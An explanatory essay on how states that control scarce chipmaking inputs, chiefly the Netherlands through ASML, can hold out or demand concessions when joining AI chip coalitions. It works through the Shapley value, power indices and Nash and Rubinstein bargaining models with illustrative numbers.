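# Holdout and veto power of chokepoint states in forming small AI coalitions

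## What makes a state indispensable to an AI coalition

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, and a few countries control steps in making those chips that no other country can yet perform. States that wanted to govern AI together could therefore agree on who may buy the chips, or the machines that make them, and on what conditions. A small coalition could do this if it included the countries that control those steps, so each of them could refuse to join or ask for something in return.

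In late 2026 the Netherlands is in roughly that position. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. He said membership would strengthen the country's trading position (Government of the Netherlands, 2026, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation*). But the Netherlands rejects the controls that much of Washington wants from it. Five months after signing, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was objecting to the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would press allies to copy American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China.

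### The chain behind an AI chip

An AI chip depends on work in several countries. American companies such as Nvidia design the processor, mostly with American software, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures it. In the factory, one machine lays a thin film on a silicon disc, another prints a pattern into the film with light, and a third etches away the parts the design does not need. The machines repeat this cycle many times (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*). ASML has a monopoly on the most precise form of the printing step, called extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, while US companies lead in etching. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Japanese companies supply silicon discs and light-sensitive coatings, and Japan's Tokyo Electron is among the largest makers of chipmaking machines.

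A *chokepoint state* is a state with legal authority over a supplier of an input that AI hardware needs and that few or no others can provide. The Netherlands is one because ASML cannot export an EUV machine without a Dutch licence. The US Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* uses "chokepoint" a little differently, for equipment that adversaries "cannot build themselves", which is the same scarcity from the buyer's side. Not all chokepoint states are aligned with the United States. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

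An *indispensable member*, which theorists also call a veto player, is one without which the coalition cannot achieve its purpose. The Netherlands is indispensable to a coalition meant to keep EUV machines out of China, but Greece, which has signed the Pax Silica declaration, is not. Indispensability depends on the coalition's purpose, not just on scarcity in an industry, so a change of purpose can create or remove a veto even if each country keeps making the same products.

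When a coalition wants to obtain an input, having a second supplier country weakens the first one's holdout power. When the coalition wants to withhold the input from others, a second supplier country is another government that must agree. For example, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon both make older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A coalition that only wanted to equip its own factories could, at least in principle, buy from either company, so neither government would hold a veto. A coalition that wanted to deny the machines to China would need both governments, because either one could undo the other's restraint by letting its company sell.

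Whether a state is indispensable also depends on how strict the coalition's aim is. Van der Lugt points out that a manufacturer without the most advanced machines can still make advanced chips by repeating the steps many more times, but cannot mass-produce them that way. Dutch control over EUV machines might therefore be enough for a coalition that wanted to keep a rival from making advanced chips in bulk, but it would not be enough for one that wanted to keep the rival from making any.

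### What a state can ask for

*Holdout* means delaying or refusing to join to get better terms. The Dutch government would be holding out if it withheld its signature until Washington dropped a demand about servicing machines in China. Delay alone does not prove holdout. The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025 but did not sign until June 2026. This looks like holdout, but the government said it wanted to move together with its European partners, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, and the European Commission did sign on the same day.

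A state holds out for a *concession*, which is anything of value that others give it to secure its membership or compliance. One example would be permission for ASML to keep repairing the machines it has already sold in China. A *side payment* is a concession from outside the coalition's own subject, usually money or something close to it, such as a cut in US tariffs on Taiwanese machine parts in return for stricter Taiwanese rules on chips.

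The money or favours have to come from the *coalition surplus*, which is the members' combined gain over what they would have without the coalition. If joint controls on lithography slowed a rival's chipmaking by two years, the surplus would be the value of that delay to the members, minus the sales their companies gave up.

How much of a coalition's gains a state can claim depends partly on what happens if it refuses to join. Its *disagreement payoff* is what it is left with if negotiations fail. For the Netherlands, that might be ASML's sales to China under current Dutch rules. An *outside option* is the state's best alternative to joining, which may be a rival's offer, such as a long-term purchase contract from Beijing. A *counter-threat* is a cost that others can impose on a state that refuses. The MATCH Act contains one. Manufacturing Dive reported that if allies did not tighten their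 controls within 150 days, the US Commerce Department would act alone through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign-made goods containing or made with US technology.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a coalition is worth 100 to its other members if the Netherlands joins and nothing if it doesn't. Joining costs the Netherlands 20 in lost sales. The Dutch government will accept no concession worth less than 20, and the others will offer no more than 100, so the surplus is 80. The table varies these numbers.

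| Situation | Least the Netherlands would accept | Most the others would pay | Coalition surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats and no rival offer | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Beijing offers the Netherlands 30 to stay out | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Washington threatens a tariff that costs the Netherlands 15 | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| Washington can control ASML's machines by itself, achieving 60 of the 100 and costing the Netherlands 15 | 5 | 40 | 35 |

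The tariff and the direct American controls are both counter-threats that lower the smallest concession the Netherlands would accept, but only the direct controls also lower the largest concession the others would offer. A tariff punishes refusal but controls no machines, so Dutch agreement is still worth 100 to everyone else. Direct controls do part of the job that the coalition needed the Netherlands for, so Dutch agreement is then worth only the remaining 40. More generally, a threat to go around a state makes it less indispensable if going around it would really work, while a threat to punish it does not. The value of the Dutch veto therefore depends largely on whether American controls on ASML would work without Dutch cooperation.

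The arithmetic gives only the limits of the bargain. In the case without threats, the Netherlands could get 21 or 99, and theories of bargaining are meant to narrow that range.

### Refusing, blocking and failing to enforce

A chokepoint state can refuse to join a coalition, join and then block a decision, or join without enforcing the rules. These three kinds of conduct are often treated as one in arguments about such states.

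A state that refuses to join a coalition is bargaining over entry, but not being a formal member doesn't reliably show whether a state cooperates. Taiwan had not signed the Pax Silica declaration when the Stimson Center published its analysis in May 2026, but it had issued a joint statement with the United States supporting the declaration. The analysis calls Taiwan "perhaps the most indispensable partner" the United States has in AI and semiconductors. The Netherlands signed the declaration but disagrees with Washington about the most important control.

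A member can block a coalition's decision only if the rules require its consent. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, decides by consensus, so one member can keep a new item off the common list. The Netherlands, which has resisted the MATCH Act, has no such veto over it because Congress can pass a law without Dutch consent, but it can refuse to adopt matching controls in Dutch law. A member with a veto also has an advantage over a state still outside the coalition, because it can ask for something at each new decision, while the outside state can bargain over joining only once.

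A member can fail to enforce export controls without saying so. Its officials can interpret licence applications leniently or inspect little, and its partners may find out late or never. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a member is enforcing the controls. In June 2026 US officials alleged that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China in breach of export controls. ASML denied it, and according to Gore-Langton nobody has published evidence for the claim. Leaks can also happen without bad faith. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, even though the United States wrote the rules they are breaking.

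If a coalition hands over a concession at signing, it gets the state's signature but no assurance of enforcement. If the coalition is worried about enforcement, it would do better to spread the concession over years and tie it to inspections, which it would need a way to carry out.

### The firm and the state

ASML owns its machines until it sells them and employs the engineers who maintain them, but the Dutch government decides whether a machine may leave the country. Van der Lugt recounts that the government approved a licence for EUV exports to China in 2018 but, under American pressure, declined to renew it in 2019, before ASML had shipped any of the machines.

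ASML and the Dutch government have different things at stake in the US bill. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a complete ban on servicing there could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Dassen opposes the bill on commercial and technical grounds, arguing that restrictions would push Chinese competitors to build their own tools sooner. The Dutch foreign ministry's main objection is that each country should set its own export rules, and a spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

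ASML and the Dutch government agree on the MATCH Act itself, but the same concession would not satisfy both. Faisal reported in December that negotiators had softened the bill, replacing an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML get US permission. If Washington gave that permission freely, ASML would keep most of its servicing income, but the ministry would still object that an American official was deciding what a Dutch company may do. A strict ban under Dutch law would meet that objection about sovereignty, but ASML would lose the business.

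The gap between a firm's interests and its government's may be wider in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese regard the concentration of chipmaking on the island as a "silicon shield" that gives the United States a reason to care about their security. TSMC, however, is building factories in Arizona. Factories abroad can bring the company customers and political goodwill while reducing the scarcity that gives the Taiwanese government its leverage.

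A chokepoint state may also share control over its firm with other governments. The United States claims jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. In the EU, member states license exports but trade policy is set jointly, so a dispute that starts with the Dutch government can end up before EU institutions. IO+ notes that ASML could face legal risks under China's blocking rules if it cut off Chinese customers to satisfy the US government. A coalition bargaining with the Netherlands is therefore dealing with a government that has real but shared control over what it offers.

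### Two claims about leverage

If a coalition is worthless without a given state, that state can threaten to reduce everyone's gains to nothing, but carrying out the threat would also forfeit its own share. This is a problem for the common claim that indispensable states can extract large concessions because the other members should be willing to give up almost all of their gains to avoid losing everything. There may also be several indispensable states. If the Netherlands and Taiwan are both indispensable, they cannot each take nearly all of the gains.

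A fair way to judge whether a concession is large is to subtract the cost of joining and compare the remainder with the surplus. In the example without threats, a concession of 25 would attract attention, but joining costs the Netherlands 20, so its net gain would be 5 out of a surplus of 80. Much of what looks like extraction may therefore be compensation. In real negotiations, outsiders can seldom observe either the cost or the surplus well.

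The other claim, that a small membership raises each state's leverage, holds only if additional members could supply what the state demanding more supplies. Greek membership of Pax Silica gave no one a second source of EUV machines, and a Greek withdrawal would not make those from ASML any scarcer. When the coalition's purpose is to deny others equipment, enlargement can even give more states leverage, because the coalition needs the agreement of each new member that could have sold it.

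The number of members and the number of indispensable members are thus separate quantities, but they tend to be conflated in the claim about small coalitions. In practice, every member of a small coalition may well be indispensable, because founders who want a small group will invite only the states they cannot do without. Each member would then have a great deal of leverage, but it would have just as much in a large coalition.

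## Power indices and the share an indispensable member can claim

Two indispensable states cannot each take nearly all of a coalition's gains. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with dividing joint gains, gives a way to calculate a specific share for each. The calculation uses only what each possible group of states could achieve together, so a state's share depends on how much the others could achieve without it. It leaves out how the states negotiate, including any threats and the timing of offers.

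### Describing a coalition in numbers

A *characteristic function*, written v, describes a cooperative game by assigning a number to every possible group of players. Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined v(S) as the amount that a group S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. For example, suppose a coalition needs American chip designs, Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Then v is 1 for the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan together, and 0 for any one or two of them. The 1 represents the whole coalition surplus, after subtracting each member's cost of joining. This is a *simple game*, one in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent", as Shapley (1954) put it in *Simple Games*.

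The *Shapley value* is one way to divide the surplus. Imagine that the members arrive one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the worth of the group already there. A member's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all the orders. For a member i of a game with n players, the formula is:

value of i = the sum, over all groups S that contain i, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

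Here s is the number of players in S, and n! is the number of orders in which n players can arrive, which is 24 for four players. The first bracket is the fraction of those orders in which i arrives after all the other members of S and before everyone else. The second is what i adds to the group.

Shapley proposed the value in 1953 and derived it from four conditions, which Serrano (2007) sets out in *Cooperative Games*. The members must share out the whole surplus (efficiency). Two members that add the same amount to every group must get the same share (symmetry). A *null player*, whose joining never changes what the coalition can achieve, must get nothing. Each member's share in two games combined must equal the sum of its shares in the separate games (additivity). Shapley proved that only one method of division meets all four conditions. Additivity is the hardest to defend as a matter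 of fairness, and Serrano calls it a mathematical convenience. But the economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that additivity can be replaced by the requirement that a member's share depend only on what that member adds to each group, which is a natural requirement when pricing a state's membership.

In a simple game, exactly one arrival in each order turns the group from losing to winning. A member's Shapley value is then the fraction of orders in which its arrival is the pivotal one. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), by Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, used the value to compare the power of legislators, and in this use it is called the Shapley-Shubik index.

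The Banzhaf index does not depend on the order of arrival. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, a study of the US Electoral College, considered every possible combination of yes and no votes and counted those in which a given voter could change the result by switching. Dividing each voter's count by the total for all voters gives the normalised index, whose values add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the idea to the British scientist Lionel Penrose in 1946 and argue that people often confuse two kinds of power. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence over whether a proposal passes. Shapley and Shubik's index comes from a theory about dividing a prize, so it is closer to measuring what a chokepoint state could demand.

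The *core* is the set of divisions that no group of members could improve on by leaving together. It may contain many divisions, one or none. Serrano presents the core as the better prediction where groups can form freely, and the Shapley value as the better standard of what members deserve.

### Five versions of one coalition

The table applies these measures to five versions of a coalition on chips. All five are simple games and much tidier than any real negotiation.

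| Coalition | Shapley value | Normalised Banzhaf index | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US, the Netherlands and Taiwan are all indispensable | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | Any division among the three |
| South Korea can replace Taiwan | US and Netherlands 5/12 each; Taiwan and Korea 1/12 each | US and Netherlands 3/8 each; Taiwan and Korea 1/8 each | US and Netherlands divide everything; Taiwan and Korea get nothing |
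| The original three, plus ten signatories with no needed input | 1/3 for each of the three; 0 for the ten | 1/3 for each of the three; 0 for the ten | Any division among the three |
| Six states are all indispensable | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | Any division among the six |
| Any four of six states suffice | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | Empty |

With three indispensable states, whichever joins last is pivotal, and each is last in two of the six possible orders. The core does not narrow down how they divide the gains, because no one or two of them could achieve anything by leaving. Even if one state took 98 per cent and the other two got 1 per cent each, those two would have no better alternative.

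Now suppose South Korean factories could do everything the coalition needs from Taiwanese ones. The coalition then succeeds once it has the United States, the Netherlands and either Taiwan or South Korea. The four states can join in 24 different orders. In the next table, U stands for the United States, N for the Netherlands, T for Taiwan and K for South Korea.

| Pivotal state | Orders in which it is pivotal | Share |
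|---|---|---|
| United States | NTKU, NKTU, TNKU, TKNU, KNTU, KTNU, NTUK, TNUK, NKUT, KNUT | 10/24 = 5/12 |
| Netherlands | UTKN, UKTN, TUKN, TKUN, KUTN, KTUN, UTNK, TUNK, UKNT, KUNT | 10/24 = 5/12 |
| Taiwan | UNTK, NUTK | 2/24 = 1/12 |
| Korea | UNKT, NUKT | 2/24 = 1/12 |

Taiwan is pivotal only if it arrives after the United States and the Netherlands but before Korea. The Banzhaf count is shorter because only three groups succeed: all four states, all but Korea, and all but Taiwan. The United States and the Netherlands could each make any of the three fail by leaving, while Taiwan and Korea could each do so only in the group that lacks the other. That makes eight cases, so the United States and the Netherlands each have a share of 3/8, and Taiwan and Korea each have 1/8.

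In the core, Taiwan and Korea get nothing. If Taiwan received any part of the surplus, the United States and the Netherlands could leave with Korea and divide Taiwan's part among the three of them. The same applies to Korea. The Shapley value gives substitutes more, and Shapley discussed the difference using a market in gloves, where only complete pairs have value. If one person owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each, the owner of the left glove gets 0.667 of the value of a pair and the others get 0.167 each, although competition would push the price of right gloves to zero. Shapley noted that owners of the more plentiful glove in a larger market could gain the advantage by withdrawing some of their gloves.

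Taiwan and Korea could do something similar by agreeing to join only together. The coalition would then need three parties again, and the pair could expect 1/3 between them, or 1/6 each, double what each gets separately. The choice between the core and the Shapley value as a guide to a replaceable supplier's share therefore depends partly on whether the substitutes can make such a pact and keep it.

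Adding ten signatories to the original three changes none of the shares, because removing the ten from every order in which the thirteen states might join leaves each of the six orders of the original three equally often. Null players like these can still have a seat and a vote. Luxembourg had one vote in the European Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972, but the other members had two or four votes each and a qualified majority required twelve, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result of a qualified-majority decision. Felsenthal and Machover use it as an example of a voter with positive weight and no power.

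Each of the six states has a Shapley value of 1/6 whether the coalition needs all of them or any four, but their positions are very different in the two cases. If all six are indispensable, any one can stop the coalition. If any four suffice, the other five can go ahead without a state that refuses. The core is empty in that case because any four states could take the whole surplus, so a stable division would have to give them all of it and leave the other two with nothing. Since this holds for every choice of four, every state would have to get nothing, which is impossible if the surplus is divided among them.

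The Shapley value can give six states equal shares whether each of them can block the coalition or none can, so it is misleading to read it as a measure of veto power.

The Banzhaf approach distinguishes a coalition that needs all six members from one that needs only four, if one skips the last step of making the shares add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover recommend skipping it for any comparison between different rules. A state's five partners can vote in 32 ways. When the coalition needs all six, the state's own vote matters in only one of the 32, the one in which all its partners agree. When four suffice, it matters in ten. By this measure the state without a veto is ten times as powerful. That is correct as a statement about influence on random votes, but of little use for estimating what a state can demand for its signature, because a holdout has the most leverage when everyone else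 has already agreed.

### When a smaller membership raises the price

Comparing the five versions refines the claim that small coalitions increase each member's leverage. Leaving out a substitute increases the leverage of the member it could replace. If the United States and the Netherlands keep the group small by not inviting Korea, Taiwan's share rises from 1/12 to 1/3, while their own shares each fall from 5/12 to 1/3.

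Having fewer indispensable members also raises each one's share, from 1/6 among six to 1/3 among three. But the founders cannot reduce the number simply by inviting fewer states, because a coalition without an indispensable state achieves nothing. They would have to choose a narrower purpose or find another way to get the input an excluded state would have supplied. A narrower purpose may be worth less, and if it yields less than half the original surplus, each of the three receives a smaller amount than it would have as one of six.

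Removing null players from a coalition doesn't change the other members' leverage. If ten of thirteen signatories are null players, removing them leaves the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan with the same claims as before. Pax Silica has added signatories such as Greece, which likewise leaves the Dutch claim unchanged.

However, null players may stop being null if the coalition decides by consensus. Suppose all thirteen signatories must approve every decision and the three states with needed inputs cannot act outside the group. Each signatory is then indispensable and has a Shapley value of 1/13 of the surplus, so the ten that supply nothing can together claim 10/13. In practice the three would probably make their own agreement, which is a reason to doubt that such a rule could give the others much. But a large coalition still has to be careful about whose consent it requires.

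Replacing one chokepoint benefits the remaining ones. When Korea becomes a substitute for Taiwan, the share going to chip factories falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and the United States and the Netherlands split the difference equally. Further substitutes reduce the factories' share more slowly. If there are m interchangeable suppliers, one of them is pivotal only when both the United States and the Netherlands arrive before all of them, which happens in 2/((m + 1)(m + 2)) of the possible orders. Their combined share is therefore 1/3 with one supplier, 1/6 with two and 1/10 with three. If the United States could make all the necessary chips at home, only two indispensable states would remain, with 1/2 each. The Netherlands would gain 1/6 of the surplus from factories it had not paid for. A government that spends heavily on replacing one foreign supplier should expect the other indispensable states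 to ask for more.

This analysis assumes that the coalition wants to obtain chips. If it wants to withhold them from a rival, Korea is a fourth indispensable state, and each state's share becomes 1/4. Korea's capacity reduces Taiwan's share in both cases, but it raises the shares of the United States and the Netherlands if the goal is to obtain chips and lowers them if the goal is to withhold chips. How far Korean factories could replace Taiwanese ones is a separate, empirical question.

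### Bottlenecks made on purpose

A state can increase its share by making its agreement harder to obtain, even if it contributes nothing more. Suppose only the United States and the Netherlands are indispensable, and each receives 1/2 of the surplus. The Dutch government then passes a law that requires Belgium's consent before it can license machines for the coalition. Belgium becomes indispensable too, so each of the three states receives 1/3, and the Dutch and Belgians together have 2/3. If Belgium gives the Netherlands more than 1/6 of the surplus in return, the Netherlands ends up with more than its original 1/2. The coalition produces the same surplus, but the United States' share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

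Shapley and Shubik had already observed in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* that when a legislative system needs the approval of several bodies, a body that becomes more susceptible to blocking gains a larger share of the total power.

Belgium seems to be a null player that should get nothing as long as the Dutch government can ignore it when it matters. But if the law is real and hard to repeal, the coalition cannot get its machines without Belgian consent, and the calculation is correct for the new situation. The problem is that the method takes the situation as given and doesn't account for who created it. A partner who expected to pay according to Shapley values would therefore have good reason to examine how each veto came about, and to refuse to pay for those that a state had arranged to extract payment.

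The issue could arise in Europe without any bad intent. If export licensing moved from national governments to a body in which several of them must agree, more governments would have a say over ASML's machines. Supporters might well want this for other reasons, such as protecting small countries from outside pressure, but by these indices it would still increase what Europe as a whole could ask for.

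### Fair division or forecast

In *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) describes the value as an advance assessment of a player's prospects in a game. Others have understood it as a fair division. Dubey, Neyman and Weber point out in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* that the two readings need different assumptions, because a fair division has to distribute the whole total, but estimates of each player's prospects need not add up to it. On either reading, 1/3 is not a prediction of what the Netherlands will get from a particular negotiation.

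Felsenthal and Machover argue that no compelling, realistic general theory of bargaining among more than two players justifies using the Shapley value to estimate payoffs. Shapley worked around the lack of such a theory by stating conditions that a good one should satisfy. Other conditions that seem equally reasonable can lead to different shares.

Some bargaining procedures do lead to the Shapley value. Serrano describes one by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If everyone accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer drops out with nothing, taking its resources with it, and the rest continue. The members' average payoffs then equal their Shapley values. Negotiations over chips do not work like this, because the United States makes far more of the proposals than it would under random selection, and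 it does not risk expulsion from the alliance when the Dutch government rejects one.

Shapley's theory also makes strong assumptions about threats and transfers between members. Saying that the United States and Taiwan can achieve nothing without the Netherlands assumes that the Dutch would actually withhold the machines. Shapley warned that the characteristic function will understate what a group can get if carrying out the worst threats against it would hurt those making them. This warning applies here because ASML would lose sales if the Dutch refused. The simple version of the theory also requires something like money that members can transfer freely to one another. A tariff cut comes fairly close to that, but a promise to defend Taiwan is hard to divide or price.

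Perhaps the most serious problem with the five versions is that they are all-or-nothing. Take the original three states, let full success be worth 100, and suppose that American controls on ASML's machines would let the United States and Taiwan achieve 60 without Dutch cooperation. Additivity lets us divide the first 60 and the remaining 40 separately. The first 60 requires only two states, which get 30 each, and the other 40 requires all three, which get 13.3 each. The Netherlands therefore gets 13.3, compared with 33.3 in the all-or-nothing version, and the other two get 43.3 each. Treating partial success as failure thus overstates Dutch leverage, possibly by a lot.

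Even an indispensable state's share depends on how quickly the coalition's achievements grow as members join. Shapley studied a landlord who owns all the land and peasants who supply the labour. There is no crop without the landlord, and each additional peasant makes it larger. The landlord's value is the average size of the crop over every possible number of peasants, including none.

In a hypothetical five-member coalition, only the Netherlands has a veto, and four interchangeable partners supply money and markets. If the coalition is worth 0 with the Netherlands alone, 40 with one partner, and 70, 90 and 100 as the others join, the Dutch share is the average of those five values, which is 60. If the values are instead 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100, the share is 40. The Netherlands gets more in the first case because a few partners are enough for most of the benefit, so it needs each one less.

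### Countries that join one at a time

Most of these calculations also ignore what happens to outsiders. Serrano sets such effects aside explicitly, as the standard theory does. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that includes them, along with the order in which countries join. Each country benefits from its own emissions, and some suffer damage from the total. The members of an agreement choose the emissions that are best for them jointly, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Countries join or leave one at a time, and the more a country would gain from a move, the more likely it is to make it. An agreement is stable when no country would gain by joining or leaving.

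To divide the payoff, Grabisch and colleagues credit each country with the change in the coalition's worth whenever it joins or leaves. They average these changes over the possible sequences of moves, weighting each sequence by its probability. If countries only ever join and all orders are equally likely, the result is the Shapley value. In another version of the model, countries are farsighted and avoid any sequence that would leave one of them with less than it could get alone.

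In the worked example there are four countries, and pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. If leaving is free, only pairs of vulnerable countries are stable, because the third can benefit without joining. When countries 1 and 2 form a pair, they gain a combined 0.42 compared with acting alone, while country 3 does nothing and gains 0.99 from their restraint.

The division also depends on the order of joining. Whichever of the two countries joins second gets the entire 0.42, because the first is credited only with what it could have had alone. Under this rule, each country would prefer to join second.

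Grabisch and colleagues then add a cost of leaving, which could be a payment or a damaged reputation. Once this cost reaches 1.424, an agreement among all four countries becomes stable, but they reach it only if country 4 starts the process, which has a probability of 0.19. Otherwise the process still stops at a pair, because a third vulnerable country does not want to join and country 4 never wants to join an agreement that others have begun. The 0.19 figure does not deserve much weight, because it rests on a convention that makes each country's chance of starting proportional to its payoff alone.

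If country 4 does start, the other three each gain about 1.37 on average over what they would have alone. Country 4 gets 4.5, the same as it would get alone, even though the full agreement depends on its moving first. A method that rewards countries for what they add when they join does not reward them for enabling others to join. Country 4 therefore has no positive reason to go first, and a coalition that needed it to would have to offer it something extra.

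The paper mentions that the exit cost could also be interpreted as a payment to keep in a country whose presence encourages others to join. The 1.424 is exactly what country 4 gives up by staying in the full agreement, so a payment of that size would only compensate it, and it could try to get more. By the model's payoffs, its membership is worth about 3.0 to the other three if they would otherwise continue without it, so any concession between 1.424 and 3.0 would leave both sides better off.

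None of the four countries is indispensable in the way ASML's home country may be, because any two of the vulnerable ones can form an agreement on their own. The model is therefore more informative about states that are tempted to benefit from others' restraint. For instance, a country whose companies make less advanced chip equipment could stay outside an export-control coalition and take the Chinese orders that members gave up. A high cost of leaving would keep such a country in the coalition once it had joined, but would not persuade it to join.

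## Bargaining models with threats, timing and several vetoes

Bargaining theory models the moves that the Shapley value and the core leave out, such as making threats, waiting for better offers and choosing when to sign. In some of its models, a state can end up worse off by making a threat, and two veto holders can get less by joining forces than they would separately.

### Equal gains over the disagreement payoff

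In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and who each know what they will get if they don't. He set out four conditions that a reasonable deal should meet. No other available deal may be better for both. Two people in identical positions must gain equally. Their choice must stay the same if deals they did not choose become unavailable. The result must not depend on the scale used to measure either person's satisfaction. Nash proved that only one deal meets all four conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. If the two can pay each other in money, and each person values every extra dollar equally, they make the same profit.

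The rule also applies to more than two bargainers. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan are all indispensable, the coalition surplus is 90, and each gets 0 if talks fail. Equal shares of 30 give a product of 27,000, while shares of 40, 30 and 20 give 24,000. The Nash solution is therefore 30 each, the same as the Shapley value.

Now suppose the United States can impose a cost of 15 on the Netherlands for refusing. The Dutch disagreement payoff falls to −15, so agreement improves the three states' total by 105 instead of 90. Each state gets its disagreement payoff plus 35, a third of 105. The Netherlands ends up with 20 and the others with 35 each. Taiwan makes no threat but gains as much from the American one as the United States does.

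This assumes that the punishment would cost the United States nothing. But a tariff on ASML's machines would also hurt the American chipmakers that buy them. If carrying out the threat also cost the United States 15, agreement would be worth 120 more than failure, or 40 for each state. The Netherlands and the United States would each get 25, and Taiwan would get 40. The United States would have done better to make no threat. In this three-state example, a threat helps the state that makes it only if carrying it out would cost that state less than half what it would cost the target.

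| Situation | Netherlands | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The US can impose a cost of 15 on the Netherlands for free | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| The same threat would also cost the US 15 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| The US and Taiwan could achieve 75 by themselves | 15 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The threat also has to be believable. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to let the bargainers choose their threats. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) point out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the results make sense only if the threats are binding. Once the Netherlands had refused, the United States would lose 15 by punishing a decision it could no longer change, so the Dutch might reasonably expect it not to carry out the threat. A penalty that takes effect by law after a fixed number of days is harder to drop than a warning from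 a minister.

The last row of the table involves a different kind of threat, in which two states go ahead without the third. If the United States and Taiwan could achieve 75 by themselves, they would reject any division that gave them less than 75 together, so no Dutch share above 15 is stable. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extended Nash's theory to include such group threats. They found that an individual's disagreement payoff should be subtracted before the rest is divided, as Nash did, but that a group's threat should work only as a limit, which changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise get less than it could by leaving.

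Vohra and Ray's result and the Shapley value differ a lot on the effect of a modest workaround. If the United States and Taiwan could achieve 60 without the Netherlands, their equal shares would already total 60, so the Netherlands would keep its 30 under Vohra and Ray's rule, but its Shapley value would fall to 10. The two theories therefore have opposite implications for a government deciding whether to spend money on a partial substitute for ASML's machines.

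Vohra and Ray also consider a breakaway group that has to divide its gains by the same rule as everyone else. The United States and Taiwan would then split their 75 equally, and neither could offer the other more than 37.5 to leave. The Netherlands could prevent the breakaway by ensuring that just one of them got 37.5 in the full coalition, because the other would have nobody to leave with. The Netherlands and that other country would split the remaining 52.5 equally, getting 26.25 each. The limit of 15 therefore holds only if the pair is free to divide the 75 in whatever way keeps them together.

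### Patience and offers from elsewhere

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the bargaining process, which Nash's theory leaves out. Two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Suppose both value a gain one round later at only a fraction δ of the same gain now, and let x be the proposer's share. The other player could refuse, become the proposer and get x in the next round, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps 1 − δx. Setting this equal to x gives a share of 1/(1 + δ), or about 53 per cent when δ is 0.9.

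The advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks, but the more patient side still gets more. Each side's share approaches the other side's rate of loss from delay divided by the sum of the two rates. If the United States and the Netherlands were dividing 90 by themselves, and a deal lost 10 per cent of its value a year for the United States and 5 per cent for the Netherlands, the Netherlands would get two thirds, or 60.

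The Dutch government may well be more patient than the United States. ASML can keep selling under existing licences during the talks, while delay gives Chinese chipmakers more time to buy machines that Washington wants to keep from them. But the United States can change this by making delay costly for the Netherlands. Binmore and colleagues use the example of wage talks during a strike, where the relevant disagreement payoffs are what each side earns while the strike lasts. A tariff that applied during the talks would therefore reduce the Dutch share, but one that applied only if the Netherlands walked out might have no effect, because the Dutch could avoid it by continuing to talk.

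A punishment planned for a breakdown would matter, though, if the talks could collapse without anyone intending it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies one model in which the parties fear delay and another in which they fear a breakdown. As these pressures become very small, both models lead to the Nash solution. In the second model, the disagreement payoff is what each party gets after a breakdown, so the punishment does weaken the Netherlands' bargaining position.

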